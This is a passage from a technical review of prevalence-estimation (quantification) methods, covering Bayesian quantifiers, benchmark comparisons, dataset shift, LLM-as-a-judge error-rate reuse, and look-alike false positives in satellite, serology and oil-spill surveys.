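Unlike the methods so far, which return a single number, a Bayesian quantifier returns a probability for every possible prevalence. It combines a starting assumption, called the prior, with the likelihood of the data. If every prevalence is equally likely beforehand and the five scores from the earlier example are calibrated, the result has a mean of 40% and a 95% interval from 3% to 89%, which is wide because there are only five items. Expectation maximisation's estimate of 29% is the peak of this distribution.

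Ziegler and Czyż published a Bayesian version of the adjusted count in 2024. The two-class version that Igiraneza and colleagues describe is essentially the Bayesian method that Flor and colleagues tested on medical surveys, so it uses only the labels, not the scores.

Igiraneza and colleagues' method, Precise Quantifier, extends the idea to scores. It jointly estimates the prevalence and the shares of positives and of negatives that fall in each of the eight bins, so the uncertainty in the prevalence estimate includes uncertainty about those shares. They compared it with 11 other methods on simulated data, two sets of HIV sequences, product and film reviews, and competition data. Most comparisons used 1,010 test sets spread evenly over prevalences from 0% to 100%.

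Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest 90% intervals that still contained the truth often enough, provided that the classifier had an AUC of at least 0.86 and the validation set was more than half the size of the test set. AUC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Expectation maximisation with bootstrapped intervals came second for precision. Its point estimates were closer to the truth than Precise Quantifier's on the reviews and the competition data, and about equally close elsewhere.

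Precise Quantifier's intervals are probably narrower than the bootstrap's partly because the two methods measure different uncertainties. Precise Quantifier estimates the share of positives in the test set. The bootstrap also resamples the test items, as if they were a sample from a larger population. With a perfect classifier and 1,000 items, half of them positive, the share in the test set would be known exactly, but the bootstrap would still give an interval of about ±2.6 percentage points. The narrower interval is the relevant one for a survey that classifies every tile.

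*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) makes KDEy Bayesian and changes the shape of its bumps. An item's class scores add up to one, so they lie within a bounded region (a triangle for three classes). Ordinary bumps near the edge of this region extend past it and assign probability to impossible scores. Confident classifiers put most items near the edge, so a lot of probability can fall outside the region.

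Their solution is to describe each item by the logarithms of the ratios between its scores. These logarithms have no boundary, but they become extreme when a score is close to zero. The method therefore first moves each item's scores closer to equal, by an amount chosen on validation data. Without this step, the method failed badly on five of the 42 data sets.

Moreo and colleagues tested the method on text, tables and images with between 2 and 100 classes. Its average rank among six methods for point estimates was 1.9, against 2.2 for ordinary KDEy, 2.5 for expectation maximisation, 4.1 for the adjusted count and 4.6 for classify and count. Its lead was statistically significant over expectation maximisation but not over ordinary KDEy.

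The intervals were less satisfactory. The next table shows the average gap between 95% and the actual coverage of the 95% intervals for individual classes, before and after Moreo and colleagues used validation data to adjust the spread of each distribution.

| Method | Average gap before adjustment | Average gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian adjusted count | 4.4 points | 7.1 points |
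| Bayesian expectation maximisation | 10.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Bayesian KDEy, ordinary bumps | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Bayesian KDEy, geometry-aware | 7.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Bootstrapped classify and count | 39.3 points | not adjusted |

The Bayesian adjusted count has the best coverage before adjustment, although its estimates are less accurate. Its coverage is probably better partly because it allows for error in the validation rates, whereas Bayesian KDEy treats its estimated curves as exact. Bootstrapping classify and count performs worst because the bootstrap measures random variation but does not remove the bias.

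The prior also affects the estimate for a rare class. Moreo and colleagues ran one test in which a few classes dominated and many were nearly absent. They gave the Bayesian methods a prior that favoured such lopsided populations, which helped. But the researchers knew what kind of population they had generated. A kiln team that assumed kilns were rare would need evidence for this from something other than the classifier's output.

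### How the methods compare

For years, researchers mostly compared new methods with others from their own field. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) announced the first competition devoted to quantification. Entrants received labelled Amazon reviews, 5,000 for a task with two classes (positive or negative) and 20,000 for one with 28 product categories. They then estimated the class shares in 5,000 test samples for each task. The organisers drew these shares so that every possible combination was equally likely. They ranked entries by relative error, which counts a miss of one percentage point 25 times as much at a prevalence of 2% as at 50%. A second edition followed in 2024.

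Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They ran 24 methods, none of them their own, on 40 public data sets. For two classes, they combined six training prevalences from 5% to 90%, twelve test prevalences from 0% to 90% and four ways of splitting the data, and drew each combination ten times. Every method that needed a classifier used logistic regression. Further runs with more classes and other classifiers brought the total to more than five million.

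The table shows average errors for some of the methods, as the percentage of items that the estimate puts in the wrong class overall. With two classes, this is the prevalence error in percentage points.

| Method | Two classes | Three to five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Median Sweep | 4.4 | 21.9 |
| Forman's mixture model | 4.5 | 23.3 |
| HDy | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| HDx | 6.4 | 12.0 |
| DyS | 6.6 | 23.4 |
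| Expectation maximisation | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| Probabilistic adjusted count, classes solved together | 5.4 | 14.5 |
| Adjusted count | 16.2 | 35.4 |
| Classify and count | 26.5 | 34.8 |

No method performed best in every case. For two classes, Schumacher and colleagues identify a leading group: Median Sweep, choosing the threshold with the largest J, Forman's mixture model, HDy, DyS and a related method by Friedman. Most differences within this group were not statistically significant. Median Sweep's success shows that the idea behind the adjusted count is sound as long as J, the number it divides by, is not small. The ordinary adjusted count did much worse because it keeps the classifier's default threshold, where J can be close to zero.

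With three to five classes, errors were several times larger and the ranking of the methods changed. The best methods estimated all the classes together, and included HDx, expectation maximisation and the joint version of the probabilistic adjusted count. Median Sweep, HDy and DyS can handle only two classes, so Schumacher and colleagues applied them to each class against the rest. This approach also did badly in Bunse's comparison.

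They also tested whether a better classifier gives a better count, by tuning four types of classifier for accuracy on the 24 smaller data sets. With two classes, this hardly helped, and several of the best methods got slightly worse. With more classes, tuning helped on average, but mainly because of large improvements on a few of the nine data sets tested. They advise tuning for the accuracy of the prevalence estimate instead. Doing so markedly improved results on the LeQua 2022 data, which came with 1,000 practice samples of known prevalence. Expectation maximisation went from mediocre to best on the two-class task, and was also best on the 28-class task.

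Igiraneza and colleagues dispute Schumacher and colleagues' finding about classifiers. In their simulations, errors shrank and intervals narrowed steadily as AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.96. The two results are compatible, because tuning a classifier usually improves its ability to separate the classes far less than that. Schumacher and colleagues also measured the error of the estimates but not the width of their intervals, which the division by J² increases when the classifier is weak. Their evidence is a good reason not to spend effort on the last point of accuracy, but it doesn't show that a weak classifier is good enough.

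### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on the available data. If the classifier gives only yes-or-no labels, the Bayesian adjusted count uses all the available information and gives an interval. If there are scores but no labelled validation items, expectation maximisation can still run, because it needs only the scores and the training prevalence. But the analyst can't check the calibration without labelled items, and the five-item example shows how far a modest calibration error can move the estimate.

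With two classes and a few hundred validation items in each, Median Sweep and HDy are good choices for a point estimate, with a bootstrap for the interval. Precise Quantifier is a reasonable alternative if the interval matters most, especially when the validation set is large compared with the target. The kiln team's validation set will always be small compared with its million tiles, so the advantage will probably be smaller than in the published comparisons.

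With many classes, the analyst should use a method that estimates them together, such as expectation maximisation with vector scaling or KDEy. Calibration needs enough data of its own. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with only 1,000 validation images and a mild shift, vector scaling slightly raised the typical error of expectation maximisation, from about 0.55 to 0.65 percentage points. Classify and count had a lower error than expectation maximisation with or without vector scaling, at about 0.4 points, because there was little shift to correct.

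Most of these methods are available in QuaPy, an open-source Python library. Its manual, *Quantification Methods*, ranks expectation maximisation among the most effective methods in almost all of the developers' experiments. However, QuaPy runs this method without calibration by default, so users have to switch calibration on. HDy, DyS and Median Sweep accept only two classes.

The published rankings are a weak guide for rare targets. Schumacher and colleagues tested no prevalence between 0% and 1%, and only about one test sample in 100 in the two-class LeQua task had a prevalence below 1%. An analyst can run a more relevant test on the validation data. The kiln team could fit each method on half of its labelled tiles, draw artificial target sets with prevalences of 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 2% from the other half, and see which method comes closest. With 1,000 negatives in each half and an fpr of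 1%, each fit would rest on about ten false positives, so the results would vary a lot from one split to the next. The test also creates only prior probability shift, because every artificial set reuses the same kinds of tile. A method that does well on it can still fail in a district whose empty tiles look different.

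## Testing whether error rates carry over to new data

Each correction in the two preceding sections assumes that a pair of error rates, the score distribution of each class, or the calibration of the scores is the same in the target population as in the old labeled data. Researchers can test this assumption with data, but for a long time they rarely did.

### Why most tests favour the corrections

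Since Forman's 2005 paper, most researchers have tested counting methods with the artificial prevalence protocol. They set aside a pool of labelled items, choose a prevalence, and fill a test sample with randomly drawn positives and negatives in that proportion. Repeating this for prevalences from 0% to 100% yields thousands of test samples from one data set.

Because examples are drawn at random within each class, tpr and fpr stay the same apart from chance, as the adjusted count assumes. The protocol tests how well a method works when prevalence changes and data are limited, but not when the error rates change. The large comparison by Schumacher and colleagues and the first LeQua competition both used this kind of shift, so they ranked methods under conditions that suit the corrections.

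Some researchers instead divide dated items into successive periods and let the prevalence vary naturally. González and colleagues explain that few do so because such data sets are rare and expensive to create, yield few test samples, and sometimes contain little shift. *An Overview of LeQua 2024*, by Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, reports that the second LeQua competition kept three tasks with prior probability shift and added one with covariate shift.

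### Six methods under different kinds of shift

González and colleagues ran the first systematic test of counting methods under other kinds of shift. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, and in most experiments labelled reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative. Each time, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 5,000 reviews and estimated the positive share in samples of 500. They compared classify and count, the adjusted count, the plain average of the scores, the probabilistic adjusted count, DyS and expectation maximisation.

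The experiment created covariate shift by separately varying the proportion of book reviews in the training and test sets. In the most extreme case, a classifier trained only on electronics reviews counted positive book reviews. The table gives average errors in percentage points. Its first column averages the results for rises and falls in the share of positive reviews.

| Method | Positive share changes by 50 points | Electronics to books, 50% positive in both | Books up by 50 points, positives from 50% to 75% | Electronics to books, positives from 50% to 75% |
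|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 16.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 23.1 |
| Adjusted count | 8.8 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Average score | 16.1 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 3.9 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| DyS | 2.9 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| Expectation maximisation | 2.7 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 23.6 |

Expectation maximisation was the best method when only the positive share changed and the worst when only the products changed. In the second column, the true share is 50% in both sets, but the method's estimates were off by 20 points on average. It treats any change in the scores as a change in prevalence, including changes caused by unfamiliar vocabulary.

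The average score gave the best estimates whenever the product mix changed and the positive share did not. It had an advantage in that test because it tends to stay close to the training share, which was the correct answer here. The first column shows the error this causes when the share does change.

The corrections did well in the third column, but it is not a clean test of covariate shift. To raise the positive share, the researchers resampled positives and negatives within each product category, which creates prior probability shift inside each category. This also changes the probability that a review with given words is positive, which should stay the same under covariate shift. The result shows that corrections can still work when the product mix changes moderately. When the mix changed completely, in the last column, every method was off by about 19 points or more.

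A further experiment changed the make-up of only the positive class, by adding or removing positive book reviews while keeping the numbers of negative reviews and positive electronics reviews fixed. This also changed the overall share of positives. The researchers call this local covariate shift, and expect it wherever a class has hidden subclasses. In plankton surveys, for example, biologists group many species into a few broad classes, and a class often grows because one of its species has multiplied. All four methods that adjust for prevalence got worse. Classify-and-count and the average score improved, because a change in the classifier's errors happened to offset their usual bias.

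In the kiln survey, for example, suppose the classifier finds 95% of large kilns and 70% of small ones, and four-fifths of the kilns in the validation set are large, so the overall tpr is 90%. In a district where four-fifths are small, tpr falls to 75%. If 50,000 of a million tiles there contain kilns and fpr is still 1%, the classifier flags 47,000. The adjusted count, which still uses the old tpr, is about 41,600. The raw total is closer to the truth only because false positives happen to offset most of the missed kilns.

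To test concept shift, the team changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive after training. Every method counted too many positives when the new standard was stricter and too few when it was looser. Errors sometimes cancelled here too. The average score was too low when the true share of positives rose from 50% to 75%, but a stricter standard pushed its estimates up and made them more accurate. A low error in a single test can therefore result from two larger errors in opposite directions.

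### Counting under covariate shift

The average score's success fitted an earlier theoretical result. If the probability of a kiln given a tile's features stays fixed, averaging that probability over the target tiles gives the right prevalence. But Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, showed that this can fail once a classifier reduces the full set of features to a yes or no. Prior probability shift still holds after any such reduction, so the adjusted count can work from labels alone.

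In the kiln survey at 2% prevalence, precision was 92% in the top score bin, 40% in the bin below and 65% for the two together. If each bin's precision held in another district but four-fifths of its flagged tiles fell in the lower bin, overall precision would drop to 51%. An analyst who multiplied the number of flagged tiles by the original 65% would overcount kilns, even though the probability of a kiln at each score had not changed.

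Tasche proved that a reduced set of features is safe for every possible target population only if it carries as much information about the class as the full set. A score equal to the true probability would meet this condition, but a real classifier's scores are estimates, and they can be especially inaccurate for kinds of items that were rare in training and are common in the target.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, instead reweights the labelled items. Each item's weight is the ratio of how common its features are in the target data to how common they are in the training data, and the weighted share of positives estimates the target prevalence. Tasche suggests using this estimate to cross-check the average score. Both estimates assume covariate shift, so agreement between them is evidence that the calculations are sound, not that the assumption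 holds.

*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2026) applies reweighting to networks, for example to estimate political opinions in one part of a social network from people with known opinions elsewhere. The method gives more weight to labelled people who are close to the target group, measured by how easily a random walk along the network's links gets from one to the other. It then uses the weighted sample to estimate the score distributions for KDEy, the kernel density method.

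The tests used three citation networks of scientific papers and two networks of Amazon products, with test groups chosen by random walks or by spreading outwards from a starting point. Reweighted KDEy had the best average rank, but the gains were often small. On the CiteSeer citation network, with random-walk groups and a graph convolutional network as the classifier, the error per class fell from 4.9 to 4.3 percentage points. On the PubMed citation network, the uncorrected average score had a lower absolute error than every corrected method for all three classifiers that used the network's links.

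Weighting can also increase the error. With no minimum weight for distant items, it roughly doubled the error on CiteSeer in the test that spread outwards, from 5.6 points without weights to 10.8. CiteSeer consists of many separate pieces, so a small test group may have few labelled neighbours. Damke and Hüllermeier suggest trying the idea on geographical data, where a kiln team might give more weight to validation tiles near the target district. The same trade-off would apply, because nearby tiles are more relevant but there are fewer of them.

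Another approach is to look for groups within which the error rates are stable. Tasche favours the sparse joint shift model, in which the mix of groups may change along with the prevalence, but items of the same class and group look the same as before. If land type defined the groups, the kiln team could measure tpr and fpr separately for farmland and towns, correct each total with its own rates, and add the results. This works only if the chosen groups account for what has changed.

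### One set of error rates for two models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow. The judge is a classifier, a correct answer is a positive, and the graded model's accuracy is the prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a shortcut that reduces the labeling needed by measuring the judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them to correct other models' scores as well.

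Suppose the assumed rates differ from the true ones by Δtpr and Δfpr, each calculated as the true rate minus the assumed rate. Putting both sets of rates into the adjusted count gives its bias:

bias = [p × Δtpr + (1 − p) × Δfpr] / J

Here J is the value calculated from the assumed rates. The correction divides the mismatch by J, so a J of 0.9 leaves it almost unchanged, while a J of 0.2 multiplies it by five. Grading more answers cannot reduce this error. Fiedler also shows that any method that recovers a difference in accuracy from shared error rates has to divide by J, so no other formula of this kind avoids the error.

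In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly 5 percentage points more accurate than the other. When the judge's J differed by only 0.05 between the two models, intervals that used the same error rates for both contained the true value too rarely, even at moderate values of J. In a second set of simulations, the judge had a J of 0.3 on one model and progressively higher values on the other. When the gap reached 0.3, correcting with shared error rates gave more biased results than using the judge's raw scores.

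Fiedler then compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the 717 biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning without its final answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's error rates. The estimates in the table are medians over resampled data, so the differences do not always exactly equal one accuracy minus the other.

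| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw scores | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that well excluded zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. With a J of 0.38 for Qwen, the bias formula predicts an estimate of Gemma's accuracy about 46 points too low, which accounts for most of the actual error of 52 points. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimated difference between the models also had the wrong sign.

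Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, with labels for both models, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 13 to 15 points. Three of its four intervals excluded the true difference.

### Checking J in each context

Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, both of which need some labels from each context. The first is J, with a confidence interval, because a small J makes any correction unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the two contexts. If its interval excludes zero, the analyst should not apply one context's error rates to the other. The biology comparison failed both checks, since J was 0.09 for Gemma and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.12.

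Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. On the benchmark's mathematics questions, Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other model. With Mistral Large as judge, J was about 0.4 for one model and 0.5 for the other. The interval for ΔJ, from −0.25 to +0.02, included zero, but it also included gaps large enough to invalidate the comparison. The shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

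ΔJ has another weakness. J is tpr minus fpr, so if both rates rise by the same amount, J does not change, but the corrected estimate does. Suppose that in a new district the kiln classifier's tpr goes from 90% to 91% and its fpr from 1% to 2%. J is still 0.89 and ΔJ is zero, but the corrected total is about 11,000 kilns too high.

Something similar happened on the engineering questions. Mistral Large wrongly accepted 36% of Gemma's incorrect answers and 20% of Qwen's, a difference well beyond chance. Because it also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct answers, the interval for ΔJ still included zero. The shared correction put Gemma's lead at 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing tpr and fpr separately would have revealed the problem. An analyst can also put the measured differences into the bias formula to see how far they would move the estimate. For a rare target, nearly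 all of that movement comes from the difference in fpr.

These checks require some of the labels that sharing error rates was meant to save. Fiedler accepts reusing a judge's error rates for later comparisons between a set of models once the judge has proved stable across them.

### Trends over time

Comparing two years of a survey is like comparing two models graded by the same judge. The trend is easier to estimate than the level only if the false positive rate is the same in both years. If that rate changes, the estimated trend is off by the change divided by J.

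Suppose kiln prevalence stays at 2%, but a new satellite camera raises the fpr from 1% to 1.5%. The adjusted estimate would rise by 0.55 percentage points, or 5,500 kilns, which is more than a quarter of the true number. An interval that assumed constant error rates would have a margin of less than 0.1 points, so the false rise would look far too large to be chance. The same change in fpr would produce twice as large a false rise for a classifier with half the J.

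A small sample of new labels might not reveal the change. With 2,000 labelled negatives from each year, the margin of error on the difference between the two false positive rates is about 0.7 percentage points, larger than the 0.5-point change. The team would need about 7,700 negatives from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it cannot label that many, it should at least report how large a change in the false positive rate would explain the trend.

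A plausible trend does not prove that error rates were stable. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, the raw scores from Mistral Large, the judge, put the two models 2.5 points apart, close to the true difference of 2.6. But the judge overstated both models' accuracies by about 39 points, and the errors happened to cancel.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

Unlabelled target items are usually plentiful, and they can sometimes show that an assumption is false. Under prior probability shift, the target's score distribution must be a mixture of the old distributions for positives and negatives, so every score bin should imply the same prevalence, apart from chance. Suppose 0.7% of the target tiles fall in the kiln classifier's top bin and 2.4% in the one below. With the validation shares given earlier, the top bin implies a prevalence of 1% and the next bin 5%. For the second bin to imply 1% as well,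 2.1% of negatives would have to fall in it, but only 0.9% did in validation. With 2,000 validation negatives, that gap is too large to blame on chance, so the team should not trust the correction.

A good fit is less informative. If a new district contained 10,000 negatives with the same score distribution as kilns, the mixture would fit perfectly and the estimate would be 10,000 too high.

A good fit also cannot establish which kind of shift occurred. Tasche points out that, without further assumptions, different target populations can have identical features but different class shares. Suppose the kiln team measured its error rates in a district with 2% prevalence, and the classifier now flags 5% of tiles in another district. If tpr and fpr have carried over, the new prevalence is 4.5%. If instead the shares of kilns among flagged and unflagged tiles have carried over, it is 3.4%. Because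 the flagged share is the same in both cases, the team would have to choose between about 45,000 and 34,000 kilns on other grounds.

Comparing features, such as the colours of the tiles or the words in reviews, has a similar limit. A difference shows that something has changed, but prior probability shift also changes the overall mix of features, so the error rates may still carry over. The comparison can also miss a harmful change. When González and colleagues changed the number of stars needed for a positive review, the mix of texts stayed the same, so no test on unlabelled reviews could have detected the change.

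Some tools claim to predict a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proved that a perfect solution to any one of three problems under shift (calibrating scores, estimating prevalence and predicting accuracy) would also solve the other two. Accuracy predictors therefore need assumptions about the shift, just as prevalence estimates do, and an analyst who doubts those assumptions needs labels from the target population.

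## How locally common look-alikes inflate an estimate

A classifier's false positive rate is an average over many kinds of negatives. In the kiln survey, most tiles without a kiln show fields, forest or water, which the classifier almost never flags. A few show something that resembles a kiln from above, such as an oval running track, and the classifier flags these look-alikes far more often. If look-alikes are a share a of the negatives, then

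fpr = (1 − a) × fpr of ordinary negatives + a × fpr of look-alikes

The overall rate can change even when the two rates on the right stay fixed, because a varies from place to place. Like look-alikes in satellite images, posts that come close to breaking a platform's rules are more common in some communities than in others.

Suppose the kiln classifier flags 0.6% of ordinary negatives and 20.6% of look-alikes. Look-alikes make up 2% of the negatives in the validation set, so the fpr there is 1%. In region B they make up 15% of the negatives, so the fpr is 3.6%. The table compares region B with region A, which has the same mix of negatives as the validation set. Each region has a million tiles.

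| | Region A, 20,000 kiln tiles | Region B, 20,000 kiln tiles | Region B, no kilns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiln tiles flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Other tiles flagged | 9,800 | 35,280 | 36,000 |
| Total flagged | 27,800 | 53,280 | 36,000 |
| Adjusted count | 20,000 | 48,600 | 29,200 |
| Precision | 65% | 34% | 0% |
| Labels correct | 98.8% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

The classifier still labels 96% of region B's tiles correctly, including nearly four in five look-alikes, but the adjusted count is 2.4 times the true number. With 2,000 validation negatives and 500 positives, the adjusted count's 95% interval would run from about 43,700 to 53,500. A map of the two regions would show a kiln hotspot in region B, although both have the same number of kilns.

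### The size of the error

Region B has the same tpr as the validation set, so only the false positive term of Fiedler's bias formula remains:

bias = (1 − p) × Δfpr / J

The false positive rate rises from 1% to 3.6%, so Δfpr is 0.026 and the bias is 0.98 × 0.026 / 0.89, or 2.86 percentage points. This inflates the estimate by about 28,600 kiln tiles.

Δfpr is the rise in the share of look-alikes (13 points here) multiplied by the gap between the fpr of look-alikes and that of ordinary negatives (20 points). A developer can shrink the gap by training the classifier on more look-alikes, but cannot control how common they are in the next region.

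The bias barely depends on prevalence, so the relative error is largest when the target is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, the estimate doubles if look-alikes rise from 2% to about 11% of the negatives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it doubles if they rise from 2% to only about 2.5%, a change in the landscape that few teams would notice.

A team that knew about the running tracks could measure one fpr for them and another for the other negatives, then weight the two rates by region B's mix. But 2,000 validation negatives include only about 40 look-alikes, of which the classifier flags about eight, too few to measure their fpr precisely. Even if the team knew that look-alikes were exactly 15% of region B's negatives, its estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 22,000 kiln tiles, more than the true number.

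### Antibody tests where malaria is common

Blood samples from before 2020 are a clean test of this mechanism because nobody who gave them could have had COVID-19. Lapidus, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plasmodium infection is associated with cross-reactive antibodies to carbohydrate epitopes*, ran such samples from several countries through a test for antibodies to part of the coronavirus's spike protein. They had set the cutoff using 80 uninfected health workers in the United States, one of whom tested positive. Ten of 13 infected health workers tested positive. The table uses those two rates to calculate the adjusted count for some of the old samples, for which the right answer is always zero.

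| Origin of samples | Samples | Positive | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 71 | 8% | 10% |
| Brazil | 80 | 18% | 21% |
| Kédougou, Senegal | 120 | 44% | 57% |
| Thiès, Senegal | 67 | 67% | 87% |
| Ghana | 45 | 82% | 107% |

The look-alikes here are mostly people with malaria. Of 163 people infected only with *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, 107 tested positive. Their antibodies bound to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of the spike protein. The percentages show how much a false positive rate measured on American health workers can differ from the rate elsewhere, but they are not national rates, because many of the donors had malaria when they gave blood.

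Surveys in Africa had estimated past exposure to SARS-CoV-2 at 0.9% to 58.5%. Some high figures may have been right, since many infections cause no symptoms and few people could get a test. But a survey that used error rates measured on another continent could not tell whether a high figure reflected undetected infections or false positives caused by malaria. *Limited Specificity of Serologic Tests for SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Detection, Benin* warns that such false positives could lead health officials to misidentify hotspots and miss people who need vaccines.

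Even a test with a published specificity of 100% can fail in this way. *Pre-pandemic SARS-CoV-2 serological reactivity in rural malaria-experienced Cambodians* used such a test, which requires a reaction to two viral proteins. Of 528 samples collected from Cambodians with malaria between 2005 and 2011, 4.4% to 13.8% were positive, depending on whether the researchers used cutoffs meant for Mali or the United States.

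Lapidus and colleagues reduced the problem with a better classifier, a test in which antibodies must bind the viral protein at two points. It flagged one of 20 malaria samples, compared with 12 for the original test, and still detected all 20 hospital patients with COVID-19.

### Warm rocks and dark water

In thermal images, the share of look-alikes can change within hours. In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*, Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018) had students pose as poachers, standing or sitting in Tanzanian woodland, while a drone flew overhead. A program flagged roughly person-sized patches that were among the hottest 1% of pixels and stood out from their surroundings.

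At one site, a morning flight at 100 metres produced 11 detections for 11 people. The evening before, the same program had produced 431 detections when 25 people were present, and only seven of them were people. Sun-warmed rocks were the main source of false positives. Flights at 70 metres produced 15 detections in the morning and 289 in the evening. An analyst who had validated the program on the morning flights would have seen little reason to correct the evening's total.

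The evening totals include some objects more than once because the camera shook and the program lost track of them. There were also only seven flights, and nobody recorded the weather, so the data aren't enough to establish how the error depends on temperature.

Oil smooths the sea's surface, which makes it appear dark on radar. Calm water and natural films from algae look the same, and both are common near the shore. *Experimental L-Band Airborne SAR for Oil Spill Response at Sea* reported that radar could not reliably distinguish these look-alikes from oil. More recently, *Enhancing Cross Domain SAR Oil Spill Segmentation via Morphological Region Perturbation* (2025) tested a model off Peru, where look-alikes can cover more of a scene than oil does. The model wrongly mapped less than 0.31 square kilometres as oil in half the scenes, but it made larger errors in cluttered water near the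 coast and along ocean fronts.

CleanSeaNet, the satellite service of the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), reported 7,513 possible spills in 2023. The European Environment Agency gives the results of the 2,464 detections that countries checked on site:

| Result of check | Detections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral oil | 133 | 5% |
| Other substance | 399 | 16% |
| Unknown feature | 377 | 15% |
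| Natural phenomenon | 65 | 3% |
| Nothing observed | 1,490 | 60% |

The 5% is not the service's precision, because a slick can disperse before a boat or aircraft arrives. If every unknown feature and every vanished slick were oil, precision would be 81%. Countries may also have chosen to check the most suspicious detections. EMSA's *CleanSeaNet* (2024) warns that detections need confirmation and may be algae, sewage or upwelling water.

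The total becomes misleading when readers use it to compare places or years. The European Environment Agency attributes the higher numbers in the North Sea and the Mediterranean to shipping, drilling and industry. That is plausible, but without a false positive rate for each sea, we can't rule out a difference in look-alikes. Detections also rose by more than 58% in 2023, which the agency attributes to sharper images that reveal smaller spills.

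People who count by eye make the same kind of error. *Specific Oil Detection by Canines* reports that survey teams on Mustang Island in Texas recorded 2,816 objects on the beach that looked like tar, but 630 were something else. Burnt wood, rubber and plastic all resemble tar, so the overcount depends on what has washed up.

### When positives are locally hard to find

The true positive rate is also an average, and it falls where hard positives are common, as in the earlier district of small kilns. If only tpr changes, the bias is p × Δtpr / J, so the estimate falls short by a fixed proportion of the true count. Missed positives can at most remove all the real items from a count, but look-alikes can inflate it by any factor.

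*Validation of Commercial SARS-CoV-2 Immunoassays in a Nigerian Population* (Ige, Hamada and colleagues, 2021) found both problems in a single laboratory. Abbott reported that its antibody test detected 100% of infections after two weeks, but the test detected only 76.3% in Nigerian samples taken 15 to 58 days after diagnosis. It gave no false positives, so a survey that relied on Abbott's figure would report about a quarter too few infections. Mild illness may be one reason for the lower rate, since most of the Nigerian patients were not in hospital and severe cases tend to produce more antibodies.

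A test from Mologic erred in the other direction. Its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 97% in an earlier evaluation, but they were 76.9% and 83.8% in Nigeria. If 5% of a population had been infected, correcting a survey with the earlier figures would give an estimate of about 18%. The lower sensitivity would offset only a small part of the extra false positives.

The mix of positives can also change during an epidemic. Abbott's test detected two of ten infections within three days of diagnosis, but 82% after one to two weeks. A survey during a fast-growing wave would include more people in those first days, so it would miss a larger share of infections than the same survey a month later.

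Doctors call this the spectrum effect, meaning that a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the range of patients tested. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the problem in 1978. A test can look excellent when researchers compare very ill patients with healthy volunteers, then do much worse among people who all have similar complaints, because those without the disease now include patients with other diseases that cause the same signs.

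The usual remedy in medicine is to validate a test on people like those who will take it, but choosing people from the same country may not be a close enough match. Ige and colleagues measured specificity on 99 old samples from people with HIV or hepatitis B, most of them probably from Lagos. Malaria is less common there than in much of Nigeria, so false positives could be more frequent in other parts of the country.

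HIV researchers met this problem when counting new infections with a blood test called BED, which labels an infection as recent if it began within about the past six months. Its look-alikes are long-standing infections that still test as recent. *HIV Incidence in Rural South Africa* followed people over time and found that the test labelled 1.69% of long-standing infections as recent. Among 1,000 people with HIV, 50 of them recently infected, that rate would add about 16 false cases to the 50 real ones. According to *Statistical Power and Estimation of Incidence Rate Ratios*, a United Nations reference group had already issued a caution in 2005 about using BED to estimate the rate of new infections.

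### What the scores can and cannot settle

Look-alikes can still inflate estimates from methods that use the full distribution of scores, even though they often score lower than real kilns. The next table shows the four score bins used earlier, for a case in which only 3% of look-alikes reach the top bin. The last column gives the prevalence each bin would imply if kilns and other tiles still scored as they did in validation.

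| Score | Kiln tiles | Other tiles in validation | Look-alikes | All tiles in region B | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 2% | 95% | 50% | 87.3% | 8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 8% | 4% | 29.4% | 7.4% | 85% |
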